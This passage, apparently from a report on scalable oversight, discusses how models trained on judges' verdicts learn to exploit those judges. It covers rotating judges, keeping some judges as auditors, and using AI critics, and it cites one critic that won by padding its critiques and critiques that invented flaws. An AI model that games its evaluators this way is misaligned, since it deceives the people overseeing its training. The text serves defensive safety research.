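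### Rotating judges and keeping some as auditors

A developer can make it harder for a model to learn its judges' weaknesses by rotating among many judges. If one person judges every comparison, a tactic that exploits a weakness peculiar to that person wins nearly all of them. If the same weakness affects one judge in ten, the tactic wins about 10% of its comparisons with good answers, and the reward model gives it a low score. The developer should also hide from the model which judge will read an answer, so that it can't adapt to each person.

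Rotating judges doesn't protect against a tactic that works on seven judges in ten, because the tactic will win most comparisons whoever is on duty. Rotation also conflicts with strict selection, which leaves fewer judges to rotate. Judges who passed the same test may also share more weaknesses.

Developers can also keep some judges out of training and use them as auditors. The model gets no reward for winning the auditors' approval, so it has no direct way to learn the errors that only they make. The developer then compares how often auditors and training judges approve the model's outputs. Suppose the two groups approved equally often at first, but after further training the training judges approve 70% of outputs and the auditors 60%. The model has then probably learned something that appeals only to the training judges. When each group assesses 400 outputs, chance typically moves the gap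 by about 3 points, so it would be unlikely to explain a 10-point gap. At three minutes per verdict, the audit takes 20 hours of work, which several auditors can share.

Auditors who share the training judges' weaknesses will miss the same manipulation. Auditors should therefore differ from those judges in background and working conditions, for example by having more time and access to sources. The developer must also avoid turning the audit into a form of training. Someone who builds 20 versions of a model and releases the one that auditors like best is selecting for anything that fools auditors, even though no version was trained on their verdicts. It is safer to treat a gap between the auditors' and training judges' verdicts as a reason to investigate.

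Auditing may be the best use for exceptional judges. Training needs more verdicts than a few excellent people can supply, and it rewards the model for exploiting whatever errors they make. An audit needs hundreds of verdicts instead of millions, and the judges' skill stays useful longer because the model isn't rewarded for fooling them. The case for using them as auditors rests on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment with human judges.

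### Giving judges an AI critic

A critic is an AI system that reads an answer and points out its flaws to the judge. Kenton and colleagues added one to their experiment and trained it to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. The share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained a model on the known answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy also held up as training continued, which is more useful because a developer without known answers would not know when to stop.

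The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Adding a critic that is trained to win adds another model that may learn the judge's weaknesses.

Whether a critic helps also depends on what the judge does with its criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger AI model with a weaker AI judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic made the judge clearly better in three pairings, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its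 claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, judges checked much less once it was present. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions were missing in the same two pairings, so the study can't show which matters more.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one short critique may be enough when the judges are people and their time is expensive. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes described flaws that did not exist.

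If people behave like these AI judges, a developer with a good critic should look for judges who can check whether the critic is right, rather than judges who can spot every suspicious quotation unaided. Researchers could test this ability by giving judges a mixture of sound and invented criticisms and measuring how well they tell the two apart. The freelancers spent 20 minutes researching each of GPT-4's answers and still did no better than if they had accepted all of them, which suggests that many people would find this difficult too.
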